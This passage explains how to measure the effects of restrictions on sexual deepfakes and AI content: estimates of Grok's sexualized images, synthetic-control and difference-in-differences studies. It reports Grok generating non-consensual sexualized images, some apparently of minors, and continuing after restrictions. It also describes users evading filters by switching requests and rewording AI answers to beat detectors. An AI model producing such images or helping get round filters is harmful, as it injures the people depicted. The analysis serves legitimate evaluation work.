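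This hardly changes the verdict on early January, since 2.7 million sexualized images in 11 days would be as alarming as 3.3 million. But it could change a comparison over time. If the true share later fell to 5%, the first tool would flag 19% of images, because it would wrongly flag 15% of those that weren't sexualized. The measured share would have fallen by 70%, when the true share had fallen by more than 90%.

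The problem is smaller for AI Forensics' figures. A tool that flags fewer than 10% of all images cannot be flagging more than 10% of the images it shouldn't flag. If AI Forensics used the same tool on both occasions, the true share in late December was at least 48%, so the tool's mistakes cannot account for the drop. AI Forensics gives no sample size for 13 and 14 January, but even 200 images would rule out a true share much above 15%.

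Fontana and colleagues had far more false alarms per true case. Their AI model flagged 2,643 conversations (5.28%), and the human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them (3.05% of all conversations). So 42% of the flags were mistakes, although the model wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the innocent conversations. The Rogan–Gladen formula also gives (5.28 − 2.30) / (100 − 2.30) = 3.05%, assuming the model missed no true cases.

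The model probably missed some cases. Three of the researchers labelled a test set of 200 conversations, 100 that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not. On both questions (whether the user had asked for such an image and whether Grok had complied), the model caught just over 98% of the conversations they judged positive. They conclude that missed cases are few, but a hundred unflagged conversations are too few to tell a miss rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. With about 60 true cases among the flagged hundred, a catch rate of 98% means about one miss among the unflagged hundred. At that rate, the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full data would include another 474 cases, and the true share would be 4.0%.

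The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures add further uncertainty. X or the users had probably deleted many of these pictures, and abusive pictures are more likely to disappear. Sexual deepfakes made up 3.0% of all 51,477 image conversations if none of the missing pictures was one, and 5.8% if all of them were.

Some of the uncertainty comes from judgement. The three labellers agreed well but far from perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They differed over whether a picture showed a real person and whether it counted as intimate. One reviewer made the final decision on all 2,643 flagged conversations so that the others didn't have to see the images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

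### Separating the paywall from the filter

The number of sexualized images is the product of two quantities:

sexualized images = all images × sexualized share

A paywall mainly reduces the number of images, while a filter mainly reduces the share that are sexualized. According to AI Forensics, verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the account's images before the paywall and virtually all of them after it. If verified users kept making images at the same rate and everyone else stopped, the paywall cut the number of images by 78%. The sexualized share would have stayed at 53%, unless verified users requested different kinds of images than other users did.

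Of every 100 images from late December, 53 showed someone in minimal attire. The paywall leaves 22 images, about 12 of them in minimal attire, and a filter that then lowers the share to 10% leaves about 2. Together they remove 96% of the minimal-attire images. In this order the paywall prevents 41 such images and the filter 10. Had the filter come first, it would have prevented 43 and the paywall only 8. Both calculations are correct, so which measure appears to have prevented more images depends on which one the evaluator counts first. Proportionally, they were about equally effective, since the paywall multiplied the number by 0.22 and the filter by 0.19.

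The volume of images fell by at most 78% if subscribers did not cut back, because some people will have paid to keep the feature. If the people who had made a tenth of the barred images subscribed, the volume would have fallen by 70%.

The paywall could also explain the fall in the share, but only if subscribers requested very different images from other users. For subscribers' share to have been 10% in December, when the overall share was 53%, everyone else's would have had to be 65%. Splitting the December images by whether a verified user requested them would show whether the two groups differed that much. If verified users' share was also around half, the paywall cannot explain the fall.

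The timing suggests that a filter caused the fall, but that it took effect before X announced one. AI Forensics found the share below 10% on 13 and 14 January, and X made its announcement on the 14th or 15th. AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had already put some safeguards in place, which is plausible because the companies had been working on the problem for over two weeks. An evaluator who used the announcement as the starting point would have counted the low figures as "before" and might well have concluded that the limits did nothing.

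There is also some evidence on the volume of images. In Bouchaud's collection of 50,000 messages addressed to Grok over the Christmas week, at least a quarter asked for an image. In Fontana and colleagues' data, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image that Grok had made. A paywall that stopped 78% of image requests and no other messages would have reduced the share from a quarter to about 7%. Refusals by the filter and fading interest could explain the rest of the gap, but so could the fact that the first figure counts requests and the second counts conversations with images Grok made.

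### What a comparison group would have shown

None of these groups sampled a similar unrestricted service, so they cannot say what would have happened on X without the paywall and the filter. The burst would surely have subsided somewhat. If the account would have returned to 35,000 images a day by February anyway, the paywall made little difference to that month's volume. But if people who had discovered the feature would have kept using it, the restrictions prevented millions of images.

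The sexualized share is less exposed to this problem than the count, because a general loss of interest in Grok's pictures would lower the number of images but not the share. But the fashion was specifically for undressing people, so its end would have lowered the share too. That is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because fashions seldom end within a week while newspapers are still writing about them every day. The share averaged 65% over the 11 days to 8 January on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's definition, and by 13 January it was under 10% on AI Forensics' narrower one.

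Press coverage could have raised or lowered demand, since more people learned from it what Grok would do and also that prosecutors were watching. Fontana and colleagues' daily figures, which come from a quieter period, stayed mostly in the low single digits for five weeks, with several days above 4% and one slightly above 6%. Sexual deepfakes turned up throughout. This seems more consistent with a filter that kept letting through some requests from a group of persistent users than with declining interest. Of the 839 people behind the confirmed cases, 170 had more than one, and those 170 accounted for 56% of the total.

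Deleted images also distort the comparison, because a late sample misses what the platform has already removed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. If the group had sampled what was left that day, it would have found about 29 such images instead of 101, and estimated fewer than 7,000 instead of 23,000. A low count for the period before a restriction makes the restriction look less effective than it was. Bouchaud avoided most of this problem by collecting on 2 January, when most of the content was still online.

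### What the filter let through

The limits on the X account also seem to have changed what people got from it. In December, "bikini" was one of the most frequent words in the requests Bouchaud collected. Conger and colleagues report that after mid-January Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in other close-fitting clothes. In Fontana and colleagues' spring data, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, whereas 54.1% involved a change into a sexualized outfit of any kind, bikinis included, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body (a case could fall into several categories).

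This pattern is consistent with displacement from one method to another, in which users switch from a blocked request to a similar one. The evidence is weak because nobody sorted the December requests into the same categories. Still, a count of swimwear requests alone would have missed most of the spring cases, which is a reason to distrust any measure that tracks a single type of image.

The filter also applies a particular definition of sexual content. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a test, published by the *Guardian* on 1 October 2026, that used an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. Grok refused to remove a woman's dress but offered a less explicit version that might show her in underwear. It removed the hijab when asked. AI Forensics argues that digitally removing a Muslim woman's hijab is a similar harm, but none of the estimates above would count such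 an image.

### Grok's own app and website

X's limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the "Edit Image" button on X sent users to Grok's website, where they could make the image and then download it or post it on X. An image posted this way appears under the user's own name, so it would not be among the Grok account's replies, which AI Forensics and Fontana and colleagues sampled. Some activity could therefore have moved from the account to the website and back onto X without changing any of their figures.

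As of 20 January, people were still making explicit images with Grok outside X. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) also reported this finding. The images were far more explicit than the ones on X, and some showed people who AI Forensics suspected were minors.

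Others can see an image from the app or website only if the user shares a link to it. The images outsiders see may therefore be very different from the rest, and they don't show that most of what people make in the app is sexual. The 2,000 conversations also can't show that explicit use grew after 9 January, because AI Forensics had no earlier sample of the same kind and the website had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025. The public account was a distinct problem because it made and published images in a single step, and that part of the harm did fall.

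xAI cannot supply the missing number either, or says it cannot. When the Canadian investigators asked how many non-consensual sexual images Grok had made, the company replied that it had no reliable method of estimating this for the app and website. X gave them a figure of 126 posts, which it had removed by 6 March after reports from users in Canada.

Most of the later evidence comes from people who checked by hand. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) describes a test that Reuters reported in early February. After X had announced its limits, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of controlled requests through Grok, which still produced sexualized images of people without their consent. The OECD's register of AI incidents records the same finding in *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). Clubic's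 *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official on Grok's website. These checks show that the restrictions did not block all such images, but they give no rate, because nobody knows how many requests the filters refused or how many images the website held in total.

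The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reached a similar position on 11 June. The Commissioner accepted that the two companies had by then put several layers of safeguards in place, but found that they had not shown that the safeguards work, and left the complaint unresolved.

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The defendants include SpaceX, which became xAI's parent company in February. The states allege that the explicit mode was designed to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). If the cases go forward, the states can ask the court for xAI's records of requests and refusals. Those records could show how many subscribers asked for such images before 9 January, and how many people continued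 in the app after the paywall shut them out on X.

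## Synthetic controls: sexual deepfakes after a US law and the closure of a major site

None of the Grok studies had a comparison service, and often no single service makes a good one. In that case, an evaluator can combine several unrestricted services, weighted to match the restricted service's history before the restriction as closely as possible. Economists call this combination a synthetic control.

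Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic controls to study two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down. People then posted more sexual deepfakes on three other sites, and the researchers concluded that the law and the closure had mostly moved the activity elsewhere. They have good evidence for the rise but much weaker evidence that it came from MrDeepfakes.

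### Building a synthetic control

Take an invented website with a section for sexual deepfakes and two sections for other pornography. A new law covers only the deepfakes, so the deepfake section is the treated unit and the other two are donors. The evaluator gives each donor a weight w, and the synthetic control for any week is the weighted average of the donors:

synthetic control = w₁ × posts in donor 1 + w₂ × posts in donor 2

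The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The method chooses the weights that minimize the squared differences between the synthetic control and the deepfake section over the weeks before the law. Applying those weights to the donors' posts after the law gives the counterfactual. The table shows posts per week, and the law takes effect after week 4.

| Week | Donor 1 | Donor 2 | Synthetic control | Deepfake section | Gap |
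|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 140 | 142 | +2 |
| 2 | 120 | 170 | 140 | 138 | −2 |
| 3 | 110 | 210 | 150 | 148 | −2 |
| 4 | 130 | 180 | 150 | 152 | +2 |
| 5 | 120 | 220 | 160 | 180 | +20 |
| 6 | 140 | 190 | 160 | 170 | +10 |

The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4. In week 1, they give 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140, compared with 142 actual posts. The average squared difference over the first four weeks is 4, and shifting 0.1 of the weight from one donor to the other would raise it to 66.5. After the law, the section gets an average of 15 more posts a week than its synthetic control. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a rise of 30, from 145 to 175, but judging by the donors, half of that rise would have happened anyway.

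The limits on the weights keep the synthetic control within the range of the donors. If the deepfake section had 300 posts a week, no permitted weights would produce a total close to that, and the evaluator would see from the bad fit in weeks 1 to 4 that the synthetic control was unreliable. Without the limits, weights such as 3 and −2 could match many past patterns by accident, and the projection would be worthless.

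### Judging whether a gap is unusual

The evaluator needs to know whether a gap of 15 is more than ordinary drift between the two series. The usual measure is the mean squared prediction error (MSPE), the average of the squared gaps. In the invented case it is 4 before the law and (20² + 10²) / 2 = 250 after it. The evaluator divides the later figure by the earlier one, which gives 62.5, because a large gap means little if the synthetic control never fitted well. Squaring removes the sign, so a fall and a rise of the same size count equally.

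To judge whether 62.5 is large, the evaluator compares it with the ratios of sections that the law did not affect. In this placebo test, the evaluator treats each donor in turn as if the law had affected it, builds a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and calculates its ratio. With only two donors, each serves as the other's synthetic control. The gap between them alternates weekly between 100 and 50 posts, both before and after the law, so each has a ratio of 1.

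The deepfake section therefore ranks first of three. If the law had no effect and the three sections were otherwise alike, each would be equally likely to rank first, so the deepfake section would do so by chance one time in three. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, is the treated unit's rank divided by the number of units, N. It can't be smaller than 1/N, which is 0.33 here, however large the gap. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 20 units.

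### The study of three sites

When the House voted on 28 April, the bill had already passed the Senate and President Trump had indicated that he would sign it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore treat that date as the day the law became practically certain. Trump signed it on 19 May. On 5 May, a notice on MrDeepfakes attributed the site's closure to lost data and the withdrawal of a "critical service provider", according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that nobody knew why the site had closed. If the provider left because of the vote, the closure's effects are also effects of the law. But if it left for another reason, such as the news organisations then investigating the site, the closure is a separate event. The vote and the closure were only a week apart, so weekly data cannot separate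 their effects.

The study covers 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, 23 of them after the vote. It calls two of its three sites Website A and Website B, because naming them could send them visitors. Website A has a section for fakes of people who meet some test of fame. Website B lets users label their own posts, and the study treats the labels "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities" as relevant. The third site is 4chan, an anonymous message board, where the relevant board takes requests for sexual images. The donors are the other pornographic sections of the same site.

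Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted new posts per week in each section. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, defined as people who had posted nothing in the previous two months. They dropped donors with sparse data and placebo units whose error before the vote was more than five times that of the treated unit, so the number of units differs from row to row.

| Section and outcome | Average weekly gap | MSPE ratio | Rank | p | Smallest possible p |
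|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737.1 | 79.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111.2 | 25.8 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +102.7 | 68.0 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": new contributors | +11.1 | 15.4 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17.0 | 6.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
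| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −64.8 | 27.1 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294.2 | 43.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Website A's gap is about half of the section's weekly average over the whole study. The gap is about a third of the weekly average on 4chan and about a ninth for Website B's "AI-generated" label. The table omits contributors to "Fakes" and "Celebrities" because no mix of donors matched them before the vote.

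Five of the seven tests produced a first place. If there had been no effects, seven such tests would produce about 0.25 first places on average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the whole pattern. With ten units, the lowest possible p-value is 0.100, so 4chan's p-value of 0.100 is not much evidence against the finding there. But it is not strong evidence for it either, and 4chan's gap, by far the largest in the table, has the weakest statistical support of the five.

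### Website A's rise began before the vote

In November and December 2024, the deepfake section on Website A had fewer posts than its synthetic control. That pattern changed in mid-March, and by mid-April, before both the vote and the closure, the section clearly had more posts than the control.

A section that starts below its comparison and ends above it may have been growing faster all along, which would have produced a gap after the vote even if the House had rejected the bill. If the gap rose in a straight line and crossed zero halfway through the 25 weeks before the vote, the MSPE ratio would be about 12, whatever the slope. Website A's ratio for posts was 79, too high for a steady lead in growth, so something sped up the section's growth. The ratio of 15.4 for new contributors on Website B is close to what a steady lead would give.

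An early rise may be due to anticipation, in which people react to a rule before it applies. Evaluators can allow for this by backdating, which means rerunning the analysis with an earlier starting date so that the weeks of early reaction no longer count as "before". Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the date to 16 March 2025, the deadline by which Britain's Online Safety Act required many websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. The average gap in posts barely changed, from 737 to 763 a week, and the gap in new contributors went from 111 to 103. The ratios rose from 79 to 635 for posts and from 26 to 202 for contributors.

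The jump comes mostly from the weeks between mid-March and late April. With the April date, those weeks fall in the pre-intervention period, which the synthetic control is supposed to match, and it matched them badly. The published figures imply that the typical weekly error before the intervention was at least 83 posts with the April date, but could have been as low as 30 with the March date. The break therefore probably came closer to mid-March than to the vote.

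Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think users may have followed the bill's progress and chosen their platforms early, or may have reacted to the British law, and they accept that their data can't separate the two. They describe the spring as a "policy window" instead of a single shock. It is odd, though, that the prospect of a ban on publishing deepfakes would lead people to publish more of them. Perhaps users expected stricter sites to tighten their rules and moved early to one that would not. Civitai, the model-sharing site, announced changes to its content policy on 23 April, but this was more than a month after the break. Hardly anyone using Website A in March could have known that MrDeepfakes would lose its provider in May, so the closure can't explain the first seven weeks of the rise.

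### The outage on 4chan

A different problem affects 4chan, which was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. Activity on the requests board and in its synthetic control returned to normal by about 19 May. The board had been lagging behind its synthetic control before the outage but overtook it soon after the vote.

The outage hit every board at once, so the synthetic control accounts for part of its effect. It accounts for the whole effect only if the boards recovered at the same speed, and they may not have. People who had waited eleven days to request an image might have returned all at once, while people who only browse returned over several weeks. That could explain some extra requests in May, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that averages 3,294 posts a week until the end of September.

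The synthetic control for this board may also depend heavily on one donor. Of 4chan's other adult boards, only the one for animated images had more posts than the requests board over the study period (1.8 million against 497,000). A weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so a mix that matches the requests board probably has to give the animated-image board substantial weight. Any change specific to that board after April would then look like an effect of the law.

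Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts and judged that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes. The people in the photos were often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The weekly counts include replies, and threads average about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts a week might mean roughly 280 extra threads, about 240 of them requests for sexual deepfakes. The sample was drawn from the whole period, so it can't show whether that share changed after the vote.

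### Did the posts come from MrDeepfakes?

Displacement from MrDeepfakes should be limited to the activity the site had before it closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report 48,734 posts there, or roughly 130 a week over some seven years, while Website A alone gained 737.

The average of 130 posts a week is too low because Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the underlying data in October and November 2023, when MrDeepfakes was less than six years old. Dividing by the shorter period gives about 160 a week. Their paper, *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, also found that the site had little activity in its first few years and grew quickly from 2021. Even if all 48,734 posts dated from 2021 or later, the average up to the crawl would be about 330 a week, less than half of Website A's gain. Uploads might have more than doubled again by 2025, but nobody has shown that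 they did. The units also differ, since the great majority of MrDeepfakes posts are videos, while a post on Website A may be a single picture or a link.

The number of people raises the same difficulty. Website A's average gain of 111 newly active contributors a week adds up to about 2,560 over 23 weeks. By late 2023 only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepfakes, and Han and colleagues found that 657 of them accounted for over 95% of the videos. If all 1,880 had moved to Website A, they would still make up less than three-quarters of its extra contributors. Displacement could still have happened through the audience, because MrDeepfakes had about 611,000 public profiles and some people who had only watched there may have started posting elsewhere after the site closed. Matching usernames or copies of the same videos across the sites could test this, but the study counts posts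 and contributors separately on each site.

MrDeepfakes was mainly a site for celebrity deepfakes, so if its users had moved elsewhere, one would expect to find them in sections for celebrities and fakes. On Website B, neither label changed significantly, and the change in "Celebrities" was a decrease. On 4chan, most requests concerned private individuals. Only Website A's section closely resembles what MrDeepfakes offered, and its rise began too early for the closure to explain it.

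The timing on Website B gives mixed evidence of migration. Posts labelled "AI-generated" dipped slightly after the vote and did not climb sharply until mid-June, more than a month after the closure. New contributors to the label increased immediately, which fits migration better. Some of the extra AI posts may also be the same kind of posts as before, labelled differently. The "Celebrities" label lost about 65 posts a week while "AI-generated" gained 103, and users who wanted to avoid attention might have stopped using the "Celebrities" label. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they cannot rule this out. They also warn against adding up the gaps, because one post can carry several labels.

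### New tools that lift only one side

Better AI tools could have caused all of these rises without any displacement. A new image model makes sexual deepfakes easier to produce but has much less effect on sections devoted to feet or vintage pornography. The deepfake sections would then grow relative to their donors even if Congress had not passed a law.

Deepfake tools were spreading at the time. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people. Most were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that on Civitai's marketplace, where users offer rewards for custom material, a growing share of requests was for sexual content. However, visits to ten leading nudifier sites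 were only 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

The placebo test does not help here. It assumes that, without the law, the deepfake section would be as likely as any donor to have the largest ratio. If a new tool raises activity only in the deepfake section, that section will always rank first, and adding donors will lower the p-value without making the conclusion more correct.

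Because of this confounding, even the direction of the law's effect is unknown. Website A's gain of 737 posts a week could combine 1,000 extra posts due to better tools with a reduction of 263 due to fear of prosecution. Researchers who treated the gain as the law's effect would then wrongly conclude that the law had failed to reduce posting.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reply that the donors are comparable because they share a platform with the treated sections, and that the size and persistence of the gaps support a causal reading. They also point out that Website B and 4chan, unlike Website A, showed no comparable rise before the vote. They acknowledge that they can't exclude other causes. Sharing a platform does help, because it controls for anything that affects a whole site, such as an outage or a surge of new visitors. But a lasting improvement in tools would also produce persistent gaps.

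A section for sexual AI images of invented people would be a better donor. New tools would increase posting there about as much as they increase deepfakes, and the Act doesn't cover such images. Website B's "AI-generated" label may already include many of them, because users apply it to anything made with AI. That would make the label a poor measure of deepfakes, but it could be a useful comparison if someone separated the images of invented people from the rest.

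Donors on the same site have their own drawback because people post in more than one section. Suppose that in the invented example, newcomers from a closed site also added 10 posts a week to each donor. The synthetic control would be 10 too high, and the true gain would be 25 instead of the estimated 15. If regulars on the site had switched to deepfakes because of the news, and each donor had lost 10 posts a week, the true gain would be only 5. Website A's donors include a section for genuine pictures of celebrities, and its users seem likely to overlap with the people who post celebrity deepfakes. The contributor names already collected could show how many people posted in both sections before and after the vote.

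### Why the gains do not give a net effect

To estimate the net effect, an evaluator would also need to know how many posts MrDeepfakes would have received after 5 May if it had stayed open. The site's data disappeared when it closed, and Han and colleagues' crawl had ended eighteen months earlier. The evaluator would also need to measure the change on every other site and in the private groups where people exchange such images, since three sites may have grown while others shrank.

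Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro nevertheless see "clear net growth". They argue that each of the three sites had more activity during the study period than MrDeepfakes had in its whole existence, and that contributor counts probably understate the growth in the audience. The comparison holds for posts on Website A, whose deepfake section had 75,297 during the study, against 48,734 on MrDeepfakes in its whole existence. But Website A may have been larger than MrDeepfakes long before the vote, so the comparison doesn't show how much the law or the closure changed the total.

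Views of sexual deepfakes may even have fallen while new posts increased. When MrDeepfakes closed, its existing videos went offline and new uploads there stopped. By late 2023, the site's videos had collected more than 1.5 billion views, or about 5 million a week since it opened. If Website A's extra posts drew far smaller audiences, total views could have dropped. The closure may also have been a great relief to a woman whose videos were only on MrDeepfakes, and the post counts would not measure that relief.

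### What has happened since the removal duty began

The study cannot evaluate the Act's 48-hour removal duty because its data end more than seven months before the duty began. Publishing such images became a crime when the president signed the Act in May 2025, but the duty, which also covers identical copies, took effect only on 19 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). The study therefore observed the response to a criminal law that was new or not yet signed.

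The study's account of the three sites gives some idea of what the removal duty can achieve there. Website A ignores removal requests and offers no way to make one. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. Website B generally complies with requests. The duty is therefore likely to matter more on mainstream platforms, which the study's figures don't cover.

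*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of forums where people share resources for making sexual deepfakes, found that members knew the Act holds platforms and people who share the images liable, but not those who teach, promote or request. The extra requests on 4chan are consistent with people there knowing this too. The study also repeats a claim from earlier research that the Act only shifted users to other platforms, but does not measure this itself.

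The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal duty in May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. Platforms risk civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but one. However, a platform can have a reporting form without removing much. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that advocates still couldn't see how platforms decided which posts to remove.

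Legal pressure may speed up removal. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes research co-authored at the University of Michigan in which X removed AI-generated nudes far faster after copyright complaints than after reports under its own policy.

Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that US authorities used the criminal part of the Act in June 2026 to seize the domain names of two sites that published deepfakes of famous women. The seizures would make a cleaner test than the events of 2025 because the law clearly caused them. An evaluator could collect weekly counts from the remaining sites, starting well before June. They could choose donors that include AI images of invented people, and look for the seized sites' uploaders elsewhere. No such study appears to have been published, nor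 any estimate of the prevalence of sexual deepfakes since the removal duty began.

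## Comparing journals, platforms and countries with and without a rule

When many journals, forums or countries adopt a rule and many others don't, an evaluator can compare the two groups directly. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the group without the rule from the change in the group with the rule over the same period. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a separate comparison for each section they studied.

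### The calculation and its assumption

The table shows the share of answers written by AI in two invented groups of question-and-answer forums. One group bans AI-written answers and the other never does.

| Forums | Before the ban | After the ban | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 4% | 3% | −1 |
| Without a ban | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −4 |

The forums without a ban supply the counterfactual. Their share rose by 3 points, so the banning forums would otherwise have gone from 4% to 7%, and the ban cut their share by 4 points. Comparing the banning forums before and after the ban would have shown a cut of 1 point, and comparing the two groups after the ban would have shown a gap of 2 points.

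The groups may start at different levels, but the method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, the share of AI content in the banning forums would have changed by the same amount as in the others. Evaluators can't observe this, so they check whether the two groups moved together before the ban. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven.

Whether two groups grow by "the same amount" also depends on the scale. The share in the forums without a ban rose by 3 points, which was a 2.5-fold increase. If the share in the banning forums would also have grown 2.5-fold, their counterfactual is 10% and the ban cut the share by 7 points. Groups that start at different levels cannot grow by both the same number of points and the same multiple. The choice of scale matters a lot for AI content, which often starts near zero and multiplies.

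### Who adopts a rule

Communities choose their own rules, and those with the worst problems with AI content have the most reason to restrict it. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) covers the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities. In November 2024, 1.2% of them had a rule about AI, compared with 17% of the largest 1%. These rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities.

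Selection of this kind can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the invented forums banned AI answers because the share was on course to rise by 6 points, not 3. The counterfactual is then 10%, and the estimated cut of 4 points is too small. But if they banned them during a brief spike that would have fallen back to 3% anyway, the true cut is zero.

*Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 communities whose rules forbid AI images with 33 whose rules don't mention them, using posts up to the end of 2023. The poster or a commenter had identified the image as AI-made in 0.21% of image posts in the banning communities and 0.12% in the others. This difference doesn't show that bans increase AI art, because communities that receive more of it are presumably likelier to ban it. Without the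 dates of the rules, it is also impossible to tell which posts came before a ban.

The trends are more informative than the levels. Posts whose authors admitted using AI peaked around August 2022 and then declined, both in communities with bans and in those without. Someone who looked only at the communities with bans might have credited the bans with the decline. However, these counts include only admitted use, and a ban gives people a reason to stop admitting it.

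Matatov and colleagues' figures allow a difference-in-differences that uses other newcomers, rather than an earlier period, as the baseline. Among people whose first post was an admitted AI image, 8.6% were still posting images a month later in communities with a ban and 17.8% in the others. For newcomers in general, the figures were 23.5% and 18.7%. The difference-in-differences is (8.6 − 23.5) − (17.8 − 18.7) = −14 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the communities with a ban put off people who openly post AI images. But hostile members may have done this without any rule, and the people who left may have gone to another subreddit.

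### Bans on Stack Exchange

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the dates of bans, which the Reddit study lacked. Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities, 18 of which banned AI-written answers between the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and April 2023. The researchers ran detection software on about 230,000 answers from that period and counted the 3.6% that it rated more than 90% likely to be AI-written. Before the bans, this share was about the same in the communities that went on to ban AI answers as in the rest. Afterwards it fell sharply in the banning communities and rose slightly in the others.

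The comparison can still work when the detector makes many mistakes. If its catch rate and its false-alarm rate are the same in both groups and both periods, the false alarms cancel out, and the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by the difference between the two rates. For example, if a detector catches 70% of AI answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, a true cut of 4 percentage points would be measured as 2.7.

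But the ban itself may change the catch rate. Stack Exchange moderators also used detection software, so they removed answers that such software can spot, and users who knew this had a reason to reword AI answers until they passed. Both would lower the catch rate only in communities with a ban. Ma and colleagues therefore have good evidence that recognisable AI answers became rarer, but weaker evidence that AI answers as a whole did. Some users may also have moved their AI answers to communities without a ban, which would explain part of the slight rise there and exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

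They also looked for side effects, matching 15 banning communities to 85 similar ones. The number of questions rose by 13% after a ban, while the share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of about 16%. These estimates come from the standard regression for such data:

outcome = community effect + week effect + β × (1 if a ban is in force, 0 if not)

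The community effect accounts for lasting differences between communities, the week effect accounts for changes shared by all communities in a given week, and β is the effect of the ban. When communities adopt bans at different times, this regression partly compares late adopters with early adopters whose bans are already in force. If the early bans are still taking effect, this comparison subtracts some of the bans' effect from the estimate.

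Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a newer method that compares each banning community only with those that had not yet adopted a ban. Neither side effect was statistically significant across all communities, but both remained in the non-technical ones, where questions rose and quick answers became less common. Parallel trends are hard to check here because the typical community adopted its ban only about five weeks after ChatGPT was released.

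### AI text without labels

For scientific papers, researchers usually estimate the share of a whole collection that involved AI, rather than judging individual papers. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) explains and adapts an influential method that Kobak and colleagues published in 2025. The method relies on chatbots' overuse of certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore". Researchers measure how often a word appeared in the years before ChatGPT, extend that trend forward, and attribute any excess to AI.

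Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, give the example of the plain word "these". From its use in 2018–2022, they projected that 33% of biomedical abstracts would contain it in December 2025, but 50% did. So at least 17% of abstracts must have involved AI. The true share is higher, because AI also helped with abstracts that don't contain the word and with some that would have contained it anyway. If β is the share of abstracts written with AI help, h the word's frequency in human abstracts and m its frequency in AI-assisted ones, then the observed frequency q is

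q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

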